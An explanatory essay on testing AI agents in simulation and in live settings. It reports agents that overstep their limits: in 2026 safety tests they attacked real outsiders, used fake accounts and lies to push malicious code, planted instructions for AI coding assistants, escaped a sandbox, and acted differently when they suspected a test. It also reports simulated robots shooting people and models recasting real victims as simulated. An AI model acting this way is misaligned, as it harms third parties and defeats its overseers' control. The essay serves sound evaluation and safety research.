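Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), mainly at Tsinghua University, faced this problem in *SAFESEARCH*, which studies what search agents do when their results include an unreliable page. These agents look things up on the internet and write an answer. A developer had already lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent page, because the code exposed the private key to his funds. Of the 8,933 highly ranked results the team collected for typical queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly poor sites. The team also put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to an agent with and without web search. Searching changed its answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

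The most realistic experiment would have been to publish bad pages and push them up Google's rankings, as fraudsters do. Dong and colleagues rejected this method because it could harm ordinary users. In one of their test cases, a user asks which home remedies parenting blogs recommend for a toddler's high fever, and the bad page advises rubbing undiluted essential oils or alcohol on the child's skin. If that page had ranked highly on Google, parents would have found it too.

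Instead, they ran real searches and added one invented page to the results before the agent saw them. The other pages were real, and nobody outside the experiment could see the invented one. They put it at the end of a list of five results, and only in the agent's first search, so that an agent that searched again had a chance to find out that the page was wrong.

For each test case, a language model generated a realistic situation, a bad outcome that the page should cause, guidelines for the page, and a checklist for judging the agent's answer. The researchers tried each case on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and kept it only if the model gave the bad answer when shown the page and avoided it otherwise. This produced 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden instructions to the agent, harmful advice, biased claims, disguised advertising and misinformation. The researchers then tested 17 models,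 running each case three times.

The results depended heavily on both the model and its scaffold. In the simplest scaffold, the agent received the results of a single search. In the second, it could choose to search up to three times. In the third, called deep research, it split the question into parts and reviewed what it had found. The table gives the share of runs that produced the bad answer for each of four models.

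| Model | Single search | Optional searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

Without the invented page, the average was 0.81%, so the page caused nearly all of the failures. Much of the advantage of deep research came from searching more. In the second set-up, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell from 74.3% to 36.7% when Dong and colleagues forced it to use nine searches instead of letting it stop early. Warning the agent in its instructions that some websites might be unreliable had little effect, but having a model screen the results first cut failures by about half. The screening model was also GPT-4.1-mini, so it could recognise some bad pages when asked to look for them, but often relied on them when answering a question.

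These comparisons would have been hard to make in the real world. Google's rankings change daily, so two agents tested a week apart would have seen different pages. In the simulation, every agent saw the same invented page. Testing one agent on all 300 cases cost $8.53, excluding the small cost of the searches, and most of that paid for pages that other evaluators can reuse.

### The defence of the simulation

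Dong and colleagues concede that a gap between simulation and reality is inevitable, but they defend simulation against two alternatives. The first is to send many ordinary questions to search agents and inspect the answers. This harms nobody, but it tests the search engine together with the agent, and dangerous cases are scarce. If the researchers found no page with hidden instructions, they would still not know how the agent would react to one. The second is to manipulate the real search rankings. They call this infeasible to do safely without access to an isolated or privileged search service, which most agent developers lack.

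Google itself could test an agent on a private copy of its search engine, with the real algorithm ranking the bad page. This would still be a simulation, but a more faithful one than an outside team can build. How much realism evaluators must give up therefore depends partly on who they are and what they can access.

The team also argue that their set-up tends to understate the danger, because they planted only one page, ranked it last and did not tell the page-writing model to be persuasive. This is a fair point about the page, but they kept only cases that had already fooled Qwen3-8B, which raises the failure rates, most clearly for Qwen3-8B itself. They rightly warn that the rates measure how susceptible an agent is under controlled conditions, not how often agents fail in actual use. To estimate that, evaluators would also need to know how often users' searches bring up pages like these,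 which the simulation cannot measure.

Their claim about good results is weaker. They write that an agent that handles a simulated threat properly can be trusted with similar ones, but they note that stealthier pages would be more dangerous than theirs. An agent that spots a clumsy page may well miss a subtle one. A failure is easier to interpret, because it shows that users are at risk of getting the page's bad advice if such a page reaches the agent.

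### The delivery robot with a gun

Some situations are so dangerous that no evaluator would stage them. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in control of a simulated robot, with the sole task of delivering a package. At each step, the model received an image from the robot's camera and chose what to do with the available tools, which included a gun.

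In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked a warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone.

The two scenes raise different concerns, because some people would defend shooting a man to save his victim's life, but hardly anyone would defend shooting a protester to deliver a parcel. The samples are also small. With 21 shootings in 30 runs, the true rate in that scene could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. If a model never fired in 30 runs of a scene, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10% by the rule of three, which would be alarming for an armed robot.

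Even so, the experiment shows why a simulation can be useful despite doubts about its realism. Staging the protester scene with a loaded gun would have put somebody in the line of fire 30 times for each model. Companies choosing a model for a robot now know that these models behave very differently in the same scene. They could not have learned this from incident records, because delivery robots do not normally carry guns. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a similar case. The company asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and the models usually complied and often targeted civilians. Some models that refused later complied when the testers made the task look like a game.

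### Is simulation really unavoidable?

Dong and colleagues call the reliance on simulation "frequently unavoidable", which implies that it can sometimes be avoided. Tests can involve real people, machines or tasks in several ways without staging a crime, and each can answer some questions that a simulation cannot.

Researchers can stage some harmful situations with consenting volunteers. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect healthy people with a disease to study it. In Britain in 2021, 36 young adults agreed to be exposed to the virus that causes COVID-19. Ethics committees approve such trials when the illness is likely to be mild or treatable in the people chosen. By the same reasoning, adults could agree to spend a week receiving messages from AI agents, some of which would try to manipulate them, as long as the researchers explained everything afterwards. This would show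 how people respond to a manipulative agent, which is among the hardest things to simulate. But it could not show how unsuspecting people respond, and it would be unethical to let volunteers lose their life savings.

Volunteers also can't agree to risks that nobody has foreseen. In a robotics experiment at Anthropic, one team of volunteers told a robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without realising that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed straight for their competitors. People made the mistake, not the robot, and the volunteers had at least chosen to be in a room with robots, which a passer-by would not have done.

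Evaluators can also use a real machine and a substitute victim. In September 2026, the testing organisation Robocurve gave AI models control of a real two-armed robot and told them to do five dangerous things, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing bleach with ammonia. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (爱范儿, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 of 100 trials. It tried to stab the doll in 19 of 20 trials and succeeded in 17. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted the task in 80 of its 100 trials. A third model, MolmoAct2, never refused but completed only 6% of the tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals across all 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task.

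This test showed whether the models can control real arms well enough to carry out such an order, which a simulated robot could not show. It is weaker evidence about their willingness to hurt a child. The instruction was to stab the object on the table that was not bread, and a model that recognized the object as a doll had less reason to refuse, since stabbing a doll injures nobody. For office agents, evaluators can similarly use a decoy, such as a bank account that they secretly own or a password that opens nothing. The agent can then complete the theft on real software without a victim, provided that the decoy is the only thing within its reach.

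A staged rollout gives a new system to a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI also released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and publishing the largest in November. Staged rollouts work well for catching common failures. If an agent would have 10 million sessions a week after full release, offering it to 1% of users for a week gives 100,000 sessions, enough to detect a problem that occurs once in 10,000. But it would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A small rollout limits the number of people exposed, but it doesn't limit the damage from a single failure that can spread.

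Monitored live trials are best at finding failures that nobody had imagined. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that such failures are a concern in robots because no factory test can predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar object in somebody's home. The same pouring movement is safe over a mug and catastrophic over a child's hand. A trial in a few homes, with the residents' consent and a person ready to cut the power, would reveal problems that a designer of simulated kitchens would never think to include. But monitoring can also hide failures. If the supervisor stops the robot in time, nobody sees what it would have done next, and an agent that behaves well because someone seems to be watching may behave differently after the supervisor leaves.

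Outsiders are also hard to keep out of a live trial. In AI Digest's *Research Robots*, the organisers gave six models their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and set them to work on their own research. An agent with an open internet connection can contact people who have never heard of the trial. Limiting it to approved addresses would protect them but make the trial less realistic.

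Evaluators can choose between a real and a simulated test when the harm is mild or reversible and the people exposed can agree to it. They can often include real hardware and software in a test as well. They have to use simulation when they need to see the agent carry out an action that would cause severe or permanent harm, or would harm outsiders.

### Is releasing a model an experiment without consent?

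One objection to this caution is that if a company tests an agent only in simulation, it finds out how the agent behaves in the real world by releasing it to millions of people. If it would be wrong to expose 100 people to a staged test without asking them, it seems strange to accept exposing millions for a product launch.

Users' agreement to the terms of service is a weak justification for staging harmful situations, because few users read the terms. People who aren't users haven't agreed to anything, including the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached.

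A better reply is that staging deliberately makes harm more likely. The evaluator arranges the temptation and removes the obstacles, and the victims gain nothing. A company that releases an agent is trying to prevent harm, and many of the people exposed benefit from the product. Most people judge a driver who takes an ordinary risk on the road differently from one who swerves at pedestrians to see whether they jump. This distinction explains why staging is worse than a careful release, but it does not excuse a careless one. A company that suspects a serious problem and releases the agent anyway is acting somewhat like the second driver.

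For now, the EU's AI Act is in some respects stricter about a small trial than about a full launch. A company that wants to try a high-risk system on 100 people before launch needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent. Once the system is on the market, those conditions no longer apply, and the act relies instead on safety obligations for high-risk systems. But the regulation that widened the testing rules in July 2026 also postponed those obligations. Other laws, such as those on data protection, apply both to trials and to launched systems.

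Medicine avoids this problem by requiring the trials before a product can be sold. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that researchers want a similar requirement for robots run by language models, with independent safety certification to standards like those in aviation or medicine. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

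The objection is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence before release and to run the first months of deployment as openly as a trial. The company would tell people that the agent is new, restrict its permissions, count its sessions and report its failures. But the objection is a poor justification for staging serious harm, because if people have a right not to be experimented on, a company that ignores it at launch does not give evaluators permission to ignore it earlier.

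## What happened when safety tests reached real people and systems?

Evaluators have nevertheless accidentally exposed outsiders to dangerous agents. In the second half of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic found similar cases in its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught an agent trying to insert malicious code into a stranger's software. All three had been testing hacking ability. AISI's case is the most useful for judging simulated tests, because its researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation and retested the same model.

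### The July 2026 incident

AISI had set its agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. To compare a new cyber range with an older one, the institute tested seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes two ways in which the set-up was deliberately permissive. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers add to their public products to block hacking. AISI wanted to know the most that each model could do, and with them on, an agent might have failed only because the filters blocked it. Both choices were common practice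 among evaluators.

They made sense for a test of capability. AISI had told the agents to attack the range, so attacking it was not misconduct. But the open connection gave the agents a chance to attack people outside the range. AISI had not set out to test whether they would take that chance, which is a question of propensity.

AISI found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the runs. In the other ten, it counted 19, all on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

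Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. While looking for a way into the range, it found an unrelated open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the task, and tried to get malicious code into it. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, opened accounts under false names and proposed a change that looked like a fix. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

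The attempt failed after a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had no part in the test, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied it and used a second false account to vouch for the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an extract from the agent's summarised reasoning, which included a plan to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the comment would look independent. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them seem harmless. The maintainer did not approve the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent.

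One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, which makes the rates hard to interpret. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, and the usual 95% interval would be about 10% to 35%, but that interval assumes that no run influenced another. There were also too few runs to show that the five models that did nothing wrong are safe. They had 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a one in 13 chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

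### Detection and causes

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal on GitHub, which hosts the project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Over the following days it reviewed all 122 runs, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted those affected. It published its account on 4 August.

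The alert came from general network monitoring. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran, so an agent had up to three days to act before anyone noticed.

AISI's explanation is partly that the agent had a difficult goal and kept trying new routes, some of which involved deceiving people. Errors in the set-up made this worse. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so these errors can't be the whole explanation. AISI also accepts blame for the open connection. It had once judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, which AISI had not thought necessary with earlier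 models.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had placed no limits on the agents' network access. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets, given that access and the missing filters. He is right about the access, but it doesn't explain why the agent invented people to put pressure on the maintainer when nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent may have thought the maintainer was fictional too. In August, AISI could not say how far that was true.

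### Rebuilding the incident in simulation

In a study AISI published in October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues tried to find out by taking the transcript of the most serious run and resuming it in a simulation, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

They could do this because the software that runs long tasks periodically has the model summarise its progress and then continues from the summary. This step, called compaction, is needed because an agent that works for many hours produces more text than the model can take in at once. The researchers produced such a summary, edited it, and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Instead of running the model's commands, they had a simulator model with no internet access write each result, using information from the original transcript where it could. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it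 direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

The original summary had called the maintainers "personas", so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers' accounts had existed before the exercise, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers ran 225 continuations for each model, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16.

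Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications, on average, before it answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the rule of three, its true chance of stopping in that situation was probably below 12%.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 went ahead in only three of 25 runs. They note that such an order would normally come from the user or the agent's standing instructions, not from a summary. The edited summary also still listed parts of the attack among the next steps, so the model had contradictory notes. That makes the three failures somewhat less alarming, although agents doing real work will also have to handle outdated notes.

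Like Mythos 5, other models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

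Mythos 5 often concluded confidently, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common argument, used in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

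Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, although the new evidence it found rarely supported this. The researchers had another model judge the tool results from 25 runs. It found that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, but they didn't know enough about the training to check.

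The reconstruction began with the groundwork for the attack already in place and the agent committed to a plan. It shows how hard Mythos 5 was to stop at that stage, but not how often a model given a fresh task would get that far.

### A hundred simulated scenarios

To see whether other models would behave the same way, the team built a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through it. Each scenario gave the agent a hacking exercise with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the agent turned to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer, and whether it tried to deliver malicious code. The table also shows how often each model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

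| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

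These percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack outsiders in an ordinary hacking test, let alone in office work. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that a language model wrote the scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. Comparing the models is more informative because they all faced the same scenarios.

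Even so, the low figures are not equally reassuring. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its main stated reason was that the attack would be too difficult. Opus 4.8 mainly gave the same reason, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not go through with the attack. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. If only practical obstacles stop a model, a more capable successor might carry out the attack.

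The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were safer or because they had recognised the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

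Clearer instructions made GPT-6 Astra much less likely to act against outsiders. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often brought out this behaviour in early testing and added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs in which the model acted against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to four of 49. The second result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%, which is still far too high for an agent with a live internet connection.

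In the same ten scenarios, without the extra line, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, the same automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The test software may explain part of this result, since a human supervisor could have said no. But companies also leave agents to work unattended, where an automatic prompt to continue may be the only answer they get.

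### When a model calls real people simulated

GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that its tool results were fabricated, so it might not have attacked a real maintainer.

The July incident makes that defence much harder to accept, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as part of a simulation when they were real. An evaluator who finds such a remark in a transcript can't tell from the words alone whether the model detected a flaw in the test or produced an excuse to continue. If it was an excuse, the model might use it again when the people are real.

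There is some reason to think GPT-6 Astra's remarks reflected real flaws. Souly and colleagues checked the errors it reported and confirmed some, including a bug in a simulated security check, but others were the model's own mistakes. They had tried to prevent errors in the simulation by giving the simulator model tools for calculations it tended to get wrong, and by letting it go back and repair a result when the tested model spotted a fault. Remarks that something is simulated are also rare outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use of its models. But if that rate held for real tasks, an agent would treat something in its surroundings as simulated in about 7,600 of every million.

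Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that the setting is not real. This seems right for deciding whether a model has a problem, because the incidents show that a mistaken belief in a simulation can lead to real attacks. But the 32% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real people, and the true figure could be much lower. The researchers themselves left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the reconstructed incident because it recognised the simulation so often.

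Anthropic had the same difficulty when it simulated one of its own incidents. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. Each time they acted harmfully, they had first written that their environment was simulated. Because this was correct, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

False beliefs of this kind also make agents harder to monitor. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning checks it for signs of knowing wrongdoing. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model had reasoned that its actions were acceptable.

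### The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

AISI had left its connection open on purpose, but OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it happened during a test called CyberGym. That test measures how well models find new software flaws, which is the ability these models used to escape. Their apparent motive, according to Willison, was to obtain the solutions to the exercise.

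The disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation. These runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. All took place in test environments connected with Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

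In the first incident, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually identified the system as real, but this did not make it stop.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In the hour before the registry removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because of the date. It later did the same in AISI's reconstruction.

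In the third incident, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models, but rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning the training that should keep a model within its operators' intentions. This is persuasive for the early steps, because the models had been told that the targets were simulated. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that its target was real.

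Such cases can easily go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and had a model examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up nothing else of similar severity.

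Other developers had related problems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August notice from Meta about a problem in an outside company's hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration. They also cite a September NBC News report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Some of these cases may have had a common cause. Johnson, writing for CyberScoop, quotes a company notice that Irregular had reported related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". When several developers use the same supplier, one mistake in its set-up can expose third parties to all of their models.

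### Realism and containment

An open internet connection gives evaluators real websites and real people, whose behavior is very hard to imitate. In AISI's test, a student noticed the malware, and the evaluators could see how the agent reacted to an unscripted public accusation. But the student and the maintainer had not agreed to help test a dangerous agent.

Closing the connection protects outsiders but changes the test. An agent that can't download tools may seem less capable than it is. To test how it treats strangers, evaluators have to simulate them, and the model may notice, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's follow-up.

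More realistic simulations also create a risk. Good cyber ranges contain realistic companies and websites, so a model has no reason to think a target is real just because it looks real. If containment then fails, the model can more easily mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic's incidents suggest that telling the model it has no internet access makes this mistake even more likely. The company now thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if their instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

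The simulated follow-up only partly supports the view that the open test was worth the risk. The open test revealed behaviour that AISI had not anticipated, which AISI describes as the kind of discovery it exists to make. The follow-up found the same behaviour in more models without endangering anyone, so evaluators did not need live targets to observe it. But they built the simulation around an attack they had already seen, and it is doubtful that they would have thought of it otherwise.

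Evaluators can restrict an agent's network access without cutting it off entirely, for example by letting it download tools from approved sites while blocking it from posting anything. AISI already used controls of this kind in its other evaluations. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a further option, which is to build two walls and place a simulated outside system between them. An agent that gets through the first wall meets what looks like another organisation, and evaluators can watch what it does there while the second wall protects everyone else. This preserves some of what an open test would reveal, as long as the agent believes the simulated system is real.

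### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of its testing could resume, after work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default, and teams must justify requests for it. Monitoring now runs during evaluations and can flag or block out-of-bounds actions. AISI also changed how it designs tests, including by checking that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. These checks address a cause that stronger containment would not, since some of the agents had wrongly concluded that no legitimate solution existed.

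Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has since promised to monitor transcripts more widely and check suppliers more strictly, on the principle that a test environment needs the same security as any other system a model runs in. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring of models' reasoning.

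Lu describes several further safeguards, some of which would have helped in July. One is an independent check that a control works. If someone at Anthropic or Irregular had tried to open a public website from inside the test environment, they would have found the live connection before any model did. Another is a shutdown procedure that covers everything an agent has started, including tasks it has scheduled or passed to other agents. Stopping the first agent at AISI would not have been enough, because it had left accounts and instructions for others to find. Lu also recommends keeping the monitor's findings from the agent, which might otherwise learn what the evaluators are looking for.

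Monitoring can limit an incident but often can't reverse it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against relying on detection after the fact. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but it ran on 15 machines in that time.

Containment may also become harder as models improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, who doubts that anyone can easily build a secure box for something much smarter than they are. The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence for his view, because it is the only one of these cases in which a model is known to have defeated a working barrier. In the others, the evaluators left the connection open, by choice or by mistake, and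 ordinary precautions would probably have been enough to contain the model.

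## How are simulated tests built, and what does each kind leave out?

When evaluators cut an agent off from the outside world, they have to give it a substitute. They can build one from real software on isolated machines, or have a language model invent one during the test. Real software gives the agent real technical obstacles but hardly any people to deal with. A language model can simulate any person or machine that someone can describe, but things in the simulation work only if the model writes that they do.

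### Real software in isolation

Cyber ranges, the most elaborate tests built from real software, developed out of simpler capture-the-flag exercises. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains why the institute wanted something better than these exercises. They are easy to grade, because software only has to check whether the agent returned the right string of characters. But most use a few Linux machines on a network where every machine can reach every other, and they rarely include false trails or monitoring that an attacker would have to evade.

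To build a range, engineers start with a powerful physical server and install a hypervisor, software that runs many virtual machines on one computer. They give the virtual machines different operating systems, including Windows, because company networks use it. They put firewalls between groups of machines, so that an agent has to break into one group before it can reach the next. They also plant clues, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is laid out. Then they add the monitoring tools that a company would have.

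When the agent tries a password, a real login system accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to predict whether an attack would work. After the run, the evaluators can restore every machine to its saved starting state and test another model.

Building good ranges is expensive. Ghanem suspects that few exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Most existing ranges are for training people, and they tend to steer the trainee towards one weakness. Programs that generate ranges automatically are cheaper, but they are poor at spreading a coherent set of clues across a whole network.

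Even AISI's custom ranges leave out a lot. They start after the attacker has gained a first foothold, because the institute thinks there are many ways to get one. Asked about tricking users into giving up their passwords, Ghanem said the ranges did not include users. Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

### The December 2026 result

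AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find.

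The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research parts. Each agent started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator in the research part and gave no further guidance. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

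GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because it leaves out unfinished runs. Leaving them out does no harm if they stopped because a machine crashed, but if they stopped because the agent ran out of time, they should count as failures.

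Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists how the test differed from a real attack. The most important difference is that no person or AI system investigated alerts, although automatic protection ran on the machines. An intruder that needs 15 hours gives a security team many chances to lock an account or disconnect a machine. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can get through these technical defences, but much weaker evidence that they could do so before somebody stopped them.

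Researchers can measure how much defenders matter by adding them to a test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares AI attackers on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders reduced the attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%. That range is too wide to use for correcting the Zero Energy result, but it shows that a defender's presence alone isn't enough to stop an attack.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the agent fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services from its starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore can't show whether the models would have got through that outer layer, but they do show that the models could defeat the hardened services behind it. To do this, the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. If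 GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the error didn't make the task easy.

Real companies misconfigure routers too, and attackers look for such mistakes, so the result can reasonably be treated as evidence about companies that have made a similar mistake. But AISI meant to find out how the models would fare against a well-secured network, and for that it would have to correct the router and run the test again.

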